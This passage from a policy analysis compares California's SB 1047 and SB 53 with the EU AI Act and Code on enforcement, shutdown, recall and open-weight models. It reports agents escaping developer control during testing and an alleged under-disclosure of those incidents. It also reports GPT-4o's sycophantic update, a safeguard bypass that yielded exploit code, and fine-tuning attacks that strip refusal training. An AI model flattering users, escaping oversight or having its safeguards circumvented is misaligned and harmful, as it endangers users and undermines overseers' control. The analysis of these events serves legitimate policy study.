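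Even the largest of these sums is small compared with the harms the laws address. SB 1047 would also have allowed the attorney general to recover damages, including punitive damages, and a developer could have owed far more in damages than in penalties. SB 53 leaves damages to other laws. Latham & Watkins notes that the EU AI Act doesn't create a right to damages either, so injured people would have to rely on other European or national legislation.

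### How much a self-written framework binds

The obvious objection to SB 53 is that a company can comply by promising very little. Anthropic warned in its August letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It suggested adding stronger incentives through tougher liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the act makes these promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company could publish a safety policy and ignore it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and that July Anthropic counted at least four companies that had them. Since 1 January 2026, it has been illegal for a large developer not to follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty even if no one has been hurt. In that respect SB 53 is stricter than the final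 version of SB 1047, which would have allowed only an injunction in the same situation.

A law that holds companies to their own safety frameworks can enforce explicit promises, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making them. If a company promises not to release a model that can help a novice make nerve gas until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, the attorney general could prove a breach fairly easily. If the company promises only to consider appropriate safeguards in light of all the circumstances, almost nothing it did would count as a breach, so a careful lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

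The act limits this tactic somewhat, because a framework must describe the company's approach to all ten matters to comply. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this might allow a company to drop an inconvenient promise, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later, although doing so would be embarrassing.

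SB 1047 and the Code also rely on documents that companies write themselves, but both set standards for their content. SB 1047 required a protocol that, if followed, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable tiers, and a provider must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. These standards are loose, and companies will argue about them, but they let a regulator object that a framework is too weak. Under SB 53, the state can mostly object only that a framework is incomplete or that the company hasn't followed it.

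Anthropic's letters suggest that this arrangement might be temporary. In August 2024, Anthropic thought that more prescriptive rules could make sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years. The two-year mark was August 2026.

### Who checks the developer's work

Outside checks would make vague or dishonest frameworks easier to detect. SB 1047 would have required developers to commission a yearly independent audit from 2026, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and produced a signed report identifying any failures to comply, and the developer would have published a redacted version. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

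SB 53 does not require audits. A large developer disclosing how far it involved outside evaluators could lawfully answer "not at all" if its framework allowed that. A developer that also operates in Illinois may still have to pay for an audit under that state's SB 315, and Californians would benefit from any improvements the audit leads it to make.

The Code relies more on outside evaluators, who test the model, than on auditors, who check whether the company followed its rules. If a signatory uses no outside evaluator before release, its Model Report must explain why an exception applies. After release, the signatory must generally give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Their tests can reveal dangers the signatory missed, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business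 days.

### Enforcement in 2026

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) listed SB 53's duties for developers in February, a few weeks after they took effect. But when California sued a frontier developer that year, the reported claims were based on older, more general laws.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had announced an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging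 Face hack*). Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, though no court has yet ruled on the dispute. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

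SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. Its penalties section doesn't mention injunctions. Bonta is asking for court orders under the general laws that would change how OpenAI works. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

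He is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court treated every person misled by a safety statement as a separate violation. Either way, the court orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

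If Bonta wins, California will be able to use its general laws to make a developer change its practices before a catastrophe happens, which is close to the power that worried Anthropic in 2024. The state argues that careless testing is itself a continuing danger to the public, so it doesn't have to wait for mass casualties. But it did wait for a real break-in, and sued four months later. SB 1047 might have allowed the state to act sooner, because its security duties began before training. Its release ban wouldn't have applied to a reasonable evaluation. But if the attorney general had shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this damaged Hugging Face's property, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

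The European Commission has so far only asked providers for information, which fits the lenient start that Latham & Watkins expected for companies that had signed the Code. In the first year, the AI Office planned to treat signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. It can now fine them even though they signed, but it will take their commitments into account when it sets the amount.

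In August, OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that would add a duty before release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. Because the state would set this duty, developers couldn't weaken it by rewriting their own frameworks. But unless legislators also raised the act's maximum penalty, a large developer that ignored the duty would risk no more than $1 million per violation.

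## Shutdown, withdrawal and recall powers

A developer may discover only after release that its model is more dangerous than tests suggested. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch such a model off, but SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. In the EU, the Commission can demand that a provider withdraw or recall a model, and signatories to the Code have promised to withdraw or recall their own models when necessary.

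### The narrowing of "full shutdown" in SB 1047

The definition of "full shutdown" changed considerably during 2024. The 16 April version, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a developer to be able to stop a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person".

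The text didn't specify which person. If it meant the developer, the duty covered the company's own computers and any it rented. If it meant anyone, the developer would also have needed a way to stop copies on other people's computers. But anyone who has a model's weights can run them with software they choose, and so bypass any kill switch. On this broad reading, a company could have published a covered model's weights only if it qualified for an exemption by reasonably ruling out that the model had, or was close to having, hazardous capabilities.

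Opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing models to limit their liability, leaving none for startups that couldn't afford to train their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Wiener promised to narrow the shutdown requirement, and did so on 5 June. The date is inferred from MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, which describes the amendment and mentions a committee hearing due on 18 June, and the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), which lists only one set of Assembly amendments before then.

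*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the edited definition, which replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. The new definition also excluded models obtained under a licence that the licensor didn't grant at its discretion and that the parties hadn't negotiated separately. A standard open-source licence fits this description because anyone can accept it.

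In thezvi's view, the bill had always been meant to work this way, but the exclusion mattered for downloaded models on rented hardware. Without it, the developer might also have needed a way to stop a copy that a startup ran in a large data centre, because the computers belonged to a cluster operator.

| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to be able to stop | Copies downloaded by strangers |
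|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | The model, its copies and its derivatives, on computers held by "a person" | Arguably included |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, on computers held by the developer or a cluster operator | Excluded under a standard public licence |
| Enrolled text, 3 September 2024 | Training, and any model or derivative "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

The final definition came in one of four later sets of amendments, dated between 20 June and 22 August. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a developer wouldn't have to be able to shut down other people's copies of a published model, because those copies are outside its control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reassured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

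The final duty therefore covered only models that a developer could already, in principle, switch off. It didn't cover a stolen copy, or one that had copied itself to another company's servers, because the developer no longer controlled it. Even a company that owns all the relevant computers may be unable to stop a model quickly. SB 1047 required the shutdown capability to be ready before training began and to work promptly. The developer also had to describe in its safety protocol when it would use a shutdown, and then follow the protocol, so a company that had written that it would shut a model down after a confirmed theft attempt would have had to do so.

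The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital network that relied on a model to direct ambulances, for example, might need time to switch to another system.

Cloud companies and other operators of computing clusters had a separate duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would need to be able to shut down any resources used to train or operate that customer's models (Foley & Lardner, July 2024). The operator could then stop a downloaded copy that its original developer couldn't, but the duty would not have covered copies on smaller or privately owned machines.

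### The disclosure dropped from SB 53

A weaker version of the idea returned in July 2025. Amendments described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required a large developer's published safety protocol to state whether the company could promptly shut down copies of models that it owned and controlled. The committee stressed that developers would not need this ability; a company could have answered "no" and complied. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the amended bill by 9 votes to 0.

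The enacted text requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer may mention shutdown in that description, but nothing in the text requires it to.

This was a small loss, but the disclosure would have burdened developers very little. The state would have learned before an emergency which companies had no reliable way to stop their models, and a company that falsely claimed to have one could have faced a penalty.

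The proposal was also too narrow. The committee limited it to models under the developer's control because open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". That is a good reason to exempt open-weight models from a shutdown requirement, but not from disclosure. It is useful to know that a model cannot be recalled, and its publisher could say so in one sentence.

SB 53 doesn't let any state official order a model off the market. The federal government can restrict access to a model through export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add a power to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

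### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall, two terms familiar from product safety law. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from deployers who already have it, take it out of service or disable its use. Deployers are the people and organisations that use a system, except those using it for personal, non-professional purposes.

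These definitions refer to AI systems, which are products such as chatbots. Article 93 uses the same verbs for general-purpose models. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission may also begin with a structured dialogue and make the provider's commitments binding instead of making a request.

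Article 93 doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, or require the harm to be permanent. The Commission could therefore act against a danger that SB 53 wouldn't count as catastrophic, such as a model that leaks medical records.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories promise to act without waiting for a request. If a model with unacceptable risks is already on the market, they must restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". The effectiveness of these measures depends on how the provider released the model.

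| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider blocks some uses or customers | The provider limits new downloads or changes the licence for later versions |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model | The provider removes the file from its own page |
| Recall | The provider disables access for existing customers | The provider asks people to delete their copies |

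### Recalling a downloaded model

A provider could probably comply with a request to recall an open-weight model without getting many copies back, because the definition of recall covers measures "aiming" at a result. The provider could delete the original file, ask other websites to remove theirs, warn known business users and offer a safer replacement. It might also try to end the licence, but many open-source licences are irrevocable. Returning the weights would achieve nothing, since a person who returns a file can keep a copy.

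Article 93 also only lets the Commission make requests to providers, so a request wouldn't directly bind a website operator who hosts an old copy or a hobbyist who runs one at home. Other laws might apply to some of these people, but authorities would have to find them first.

Recalls work better for cars than for downloaded AI models. If a manufacturer repairs 95% of the cars with faulty brakes, it prevents roughly 95% of the accidents those brakes would have caused. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% of them delete it, 500 people still have it, and any of them can put it back online. The people who comply are also likely to be the least dangerous, because criminals will ignore a recall notice that a bank's legal department would take seriously.

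A recall could still help by removing the model from ordinary businesses and large cloud services. Very large models are hard to run without such cloud services. A recall would help most against accidents and casual misuse. Not publishing the weights is the only option in Measure 4.2 that is fully effective against a determined group with its own hardware.

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not publicly asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The best evidence about withdrawal therefore comes from hosted models that companies disabled for other reasons.

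### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

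OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early view was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's tests before release looked good, and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

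This is an example of something a developer can learn only by releasing a model. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could act on what it learned within days by restoring the older version, and customers lost very little. If it had published the updated weights, it could have released a better version but couldn't have replaced the copies already in use.

The rollback stopped the new version from advising users, but it couldn't undo what they had already done. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful content. If a user had stopped taking his medication because the chatbot encouraged him, restoring the old version wouldn't have prompted him to start again. Such cases could matter even if they affected only a small proportion of users, since 500 million people used ChatGPT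 each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

None of the laws compared here required the rollback. SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules had not yet taken effect. Even today, harm spread over thousands of unrelated conversations would probably not count as catastrophic under SB 53, because of its single-incident rule.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government caused the second withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

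Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Department of Commerce issued the order, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

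Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This account is Anthropic's own, and the company says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

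The suspension prevented people from using the method on Fable 5 while Anthropic trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic couldn't retrieve answers that users had saved between 9 and 12 June, including any exploits. But it required Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days, so conversations from launch day should still have been available when access returned, which could help the company identify misuse.

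If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order also did little to limit the capability that worried the government. One of the models that reproduced the results was Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer has generally published the weights of its Kimi models. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model throughout the suspension.

The order also hindered defenders, as partners that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks, until the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. SB 1047's requirement to consider a shutdown's effects on critical infrastructure would have been relevant, although that bill concerned shutdowns by developers.

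Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The objection is persuasive if the flaws were as minor as the company says. But the government could correct a mistaken suspension fairly easily, because Anthropic still had the model and could restore access.

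Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Article 93 comes closer to this than the June order did, because the Commission can question the provider and discuss remedies before acting. Those discussions might delay the withdrawal of a hosted model by a few weeks, but if the model were open-weight, people could keep downloading it in the meantime.

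## Open-weight models and the exemptions they receive

Nobody can recall a published model, but none of the three laws openly puts the heaviest duties on developers who plan to publish weights, as a law focused mainly on recallability would. SB 1047 and SB 53 have no separate rules for open-weight models, and the EU's AI Act exempts many of them from some paperwork. The laws differ more in how far they hold the publisher responsible for what other people do with the copies.

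### The EU's documentation exemption

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation and information duties don't apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information about its use. *Article 54* also exempts such providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative within it.

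These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open-source licence aren't enough to excuse such a model.

| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
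| EU representative, for foreign providers | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, safeguards, security, incident reports | No ordinary model has these duties | Applies |

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the exemption. Open-source models can help research and the European economy, and a provider that publishes the weights and architecture is already being transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the duties on both still apply.

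Neither reason concerns how dangerous a model is. The Act imposes safety duties only on providers of models with systemic risk, and the exemption doesn't cover those models, so publishing the weights never frees a provider from a safety duty. If an open-source model not classed as having systemic risk turned out to be dangerous, its publisher might have no technical documentation to show the authorities, but they could download the model and test it themselves.

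### Which licences qualify

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and a licence that withholds any of these rights doesn't qualify. The guidelines list several restrictions that would disqualify a licence:

- limiting the model to research or non-commercial use
- forbidding users to pass the model on
- requiring an additional licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
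- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A licence with that condition fails the Commission's test, even though the weights are available for download.

The publisher also can't make money from access. It can't offer the model free to academics and charge companies, make users buy support, or host the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless it is purely for security. The publisher can still sell optional services, including a premium version with more features.

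A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and objective. The publisher may also verify people's identities before they download the model, but can't unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.

These conditions give limited protection. A criminal can ignore a licence, and an identity check applies only to people who get the model from the publisher. Because the licence must allow redistribution, a verified user can generally pass the file to someone who was never checked. To qualify for the exemption, a publisher therefore has to give up much of the control that might have helped it contain the model later. A publisher that kept the right to stop redistribution would have slightly more control, but it would lose the exemption and have more paperwork to complete.

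### Open-weight models above the EU threshold

A company that uploads a model to a public repository has placed it on the EU market, even if it charges nothing. The company, not the repository, is the model's provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk or the provider learns that the model will meet it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* contains the Act's clearest acknowledgement that publishing weights affects the timing of regulation. It describes early notice as "especially important" for planned open-source releases, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out afterwards. But the deadline is the same for hosted models, and the recital doesn't create a waiting period before publication.

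Under the guidelines, a provider can't cite good safeguards to argue that its model has no systemic risk. This matters particularly for an open-weight model, since other people may be able to remove the safeguards. The guidelines also require a provider that contests the classification to comply while the Commission considers its arguments, so it can't use the dispute to publish without an assessment.

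If a foreign developer clearly bars people from distributing or using its model in the EU, the European Commission doesn't treat the developer as the provider. A company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. This makes sense for commercial products, but someone in the EU can still download the model and use it for fraud without putting any product on the market.

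People who modify a model can also become providers. The guidelines set a rough threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would need to use more than 2 × 10^25. The modifier would then have the full duties for systemic-risk models, because the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach this level at present.

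A modifier who stays below the threshold normally has no duties as a provider of the model. The original provider must still plan for these smaller modifications, at least if it has signed the Code, which requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning.

### Staged access and security in the Code

Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safeguards appropriate to how the provider releases its model. Several of the example safeguards it lists are much less effective once the weights are public.

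| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Still works, unless someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Monitoring and filtering requests and answers | Works only if whoever runs the copy chooses to do it |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Works until someone removes it |
| Limiting access to approved users | The publisher can no longer enforce it |
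| Offering tools that help others reduce the risk | Works for people who want to use them |

One safeguard the Code gives as an example is staged access to the model, which may include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The Code suggests expanding access gradually in light of monitoring, but it doesn't specify how long this initial stage should last or what the provider should find out during it. A provider can choose other safeguards instead.

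The Code's acceptance test may force some providers to delay open release, even though the Code has no special rule against it. Suppose a hosted model's risks are acceptable only because a filter blocks requests for help with weapons. If the provider published the weights, users could run the model without the filter, so the provider would need another reason to consider the risks acceptable.

Providers also find it harder to monitor a model after publishing its weights. A provider can examine the requests people send to its servers, but for downloaded copies it must rely on other methods, such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. The Code defines this monitoring as lasting until the model is retired from the market. A provider that deleted its download page could argue that its duty had ended, even if other people were still using and sharing their copies.

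Commitment 6, on security, requires signatories to protect their models from theft and choose which kinds of attacker to guard against, including outside groups that don't work for a state. For this purpose, the Code describes an attacker roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The duty lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them.

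Guarding model weights is pointless once anyone can download them, but the exemption doesn't require the provider to have published them. Read literally, it would end the duty to protect them even if a thief posted stolen weights on an obscure website, when quick action might still keep most people from getting them. A better rule would end the duty only when the provider had chosen to publish the weights or further protection was clearly useless.

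Commitment 6 also exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that people can already download. This exemption is based on the marginal risk from theft. A criminal gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download, so the provider can spend its security budget elsewhere.

The comparison may be difficult, however. A hosted model might be worse than a published one at mathematics and translation but better at finding software flaws. The Code doesn't specify whether the hosted model would then count as inferior. It shouldn't, because a thief who wanted to carry out cyberattacks would still gain something by stealing it. A provider should have to show that its model is weaker than the published one in every capability that matters for systemic risk.

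The published model also doesn't have to be safe. Even if the company that published it never assessed it, the model would end the security duty for every signatory with a weaker model. Since nobody can recall the published weights, the exemption would be practically permanent.

Commitment 6 compares a model with whatever is already available, but the Code sets a stricter test for relief from other duties, which compares the model with one that seems safe. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than this reference model, its provider can skip some updates to the AI Office and needn't publish a summary of the Model Report. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full risk assessment, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

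The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a principle that commitments might need adapting for developers who freely release weights, because they have different tools for assessing and reducing risk. Since these developers can't monitor every user, the principle could have supported either lighter duties or stricter ones before release. The recitals of the final safety chapter don't include it.

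### Responsibility for copies under SB 1047

SB 1047 had no open-source exemption. The duty to take reasonable care before release applied to both the original model and "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software.

The modifications developers had to test for included removing safeguards, so good refusal training would not have been enough for an open-weight release. Developers needed to consider how dangerous the model would be once someone else had removed that training. The ban on unreasonable risks also applied to derivatives.

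The California Legislature's enrolled bill would have voided any contract that required people to take on a developer's liability for a violation in exchange for using its products. A developer could still have used a licence to forbid dangerous uses of an open-weight model, but not to shift its liability under the bill to people who downloaded the model.

Some duties might also have lasted indefinitely. A developer had to file a statement of compliance every year while a covered model remained in use or available to the public. The developer of a hosted model could end this duty by withdrawing the model, but if other websites kept offering copies of an open-weight model for 20 years, the state could have argued that its developer still had to file.

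Responsibility for a fine-tuned copy shifted away from the original developer if the fine-tuning created a new covered model, which took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible. But the oddly worded section 22602(f)(3) counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and still cost more than $10 million.

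| Computing power used for fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Neither category, read literally |
| Above 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Neither category, read literally |

At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations. The clause would cover only fine-tuning that used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would leave out a copy that someone had modified for $200. If computing became three times cheaper, $10 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and almost no fine-tuned copy would meet both conditions.

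The drafters probably didn't intend this. They most likely repeated the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without noticing its effect here. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. It adds that a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning isn't a developer and has no obligations. On that interpretation, a hobbyist could modify a model freely while the company that published it remained responsible for the risk.

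A court could have reached a similar result from other parts of the bill. Critical harm included harm that the original model "materially enabled". If someone spent $200 removing a model's safeguards and used the result in an attack, the state could argue that the original had enabled the attack, whether or not the modified copy counted as a derivative. The testing rules also required the developer to consider harmful modifications, however little they cost to make.

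Even heavy fine-tuning wouldn't have fully relieved the original developer of responsibility. Before publishing its model, the original developer would have had to address in its tests the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The new developer would then have had its own duties.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU's one-third rule gives a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's. For a model trained with 10^27, the EU threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same unless the state agency changed it. The Commission uses a fraction because the same modification takes more computing power on a larger model.

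### SB 53's silence on published weights

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. A developer that publishes its model's weights has to produce the same transparency report as one that offers a hosted model. However, the list of required contents in AGORA's copy of the law doesn't include whether people can download the weights.

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement no longer applies to the weights once the developer publishes them. The result is much the same as under the Code, except that SB 53 requires a description of the developer's practices without setting a standard for them, and has no exemption for a model that is weaker than one already published.

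The act has no separate term for modified copies. A developer that lets the public modify its model can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards, and a careful assessment of catastrophic risk would account for this. But a company that tested only the version it published might comply with its own framework while learning little about the versions criminals would use.

### Whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning

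Publishers could meet these duties more easily if safeguards survived in copies they don't control. People can often remove refusal training from open-weight models, so researchers have looked for protections that are harder to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering as a safeguard. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after the main training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

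The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore help most against people who don't know what to look for. It may also work better for specialised biology than for cyberattacks, because a model that can find and fix software flaws already contains much of the knowledge an attacker needs. The models were far smaller than frontier models.

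The experiment also shows that the legal thresholds for fine-tuning have little to do with danger. The heaviest attack used about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. That would cost about $12 at one dollar per 10^18 operations. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is more than two million times higher. A threshold that high can catch companies making what is effectively a new model, but not people who cheaply make an existing model more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to give the original publisher some responsibility for small modifications.

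Developers should be cautious about claims that a safeguard is durable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined several published defences and found that tests could easily make them seem stronger than they were. If tests prove too optimistic, the provider of a hosted model can add another filter, but a publisher of open weights can only put the improvement into the next version.

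Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The modified version still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

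This test is close to the one SB 1047 would have required, because it examined what the model could do after other people modified it. It is also more informative than testing whether the published version refuses dangerous requests. But OpenAI could only estimate the worst case with the methods it had in 2025, and people can later apply better methods to the same weights.

### More scrutiny or only marginal risk

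The case for stricter rules before publication follows from the value of waiting. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of danger justified delaying an unrecallable release but not a recallable one. A publisher also has to anticipate more, because the assessment of a hosted model needs to be right only until the next review, while the assessment of an open-weight model has to hold for as long as anyone can use the copies. In that time, people may find new ways to remove the model's safeguards or connect it to more powerful tools.

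Opponents of special rules reply that regulators should consider only marginal risk. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or another downloadable model, blocking one more release achieves little and deprives everyone else of the benefits. Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking the developer's permission, and small companies can run it without depending on a provider. The Code itself accepts publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access.

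The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration largely took this view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It compared the risks of open models with those of closed models and other existing technology, and concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting the publication of weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of mid-2024, but much more capable models have appeared since.

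Opponents also argue that delay achieves little because other developers soon release similar models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

If a developer hosts a new model for four months before releasing its weights, software companies can use it to find and fix many flaws before attackers get a downloadable model that can find them too. The same delay would help much less against a pathogen if a vaccine took years to develop. Staged access is therefore a more convincing answer to cyber risks than to biological ones, unless tests during the hosted stage lead the developer not to release the weights at all.

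Another limitation is that the estimates compare open models with the best closed ones, while the argument depends on how soon a second open model would appear if the developer of the first decided not to publish it. If only one company was ready to release weights at that level, its decision could make a difference for much longer than four months.

The argument that someone else will publish anyway is stronger for a company than for a legislator. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and two of them each have an independent 60% chance of publishing within a year. If the third holds back, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of the others will publish. But the argument depends on the others remaining free to publish, and a law could restrict all three by requiring them to test their models first.

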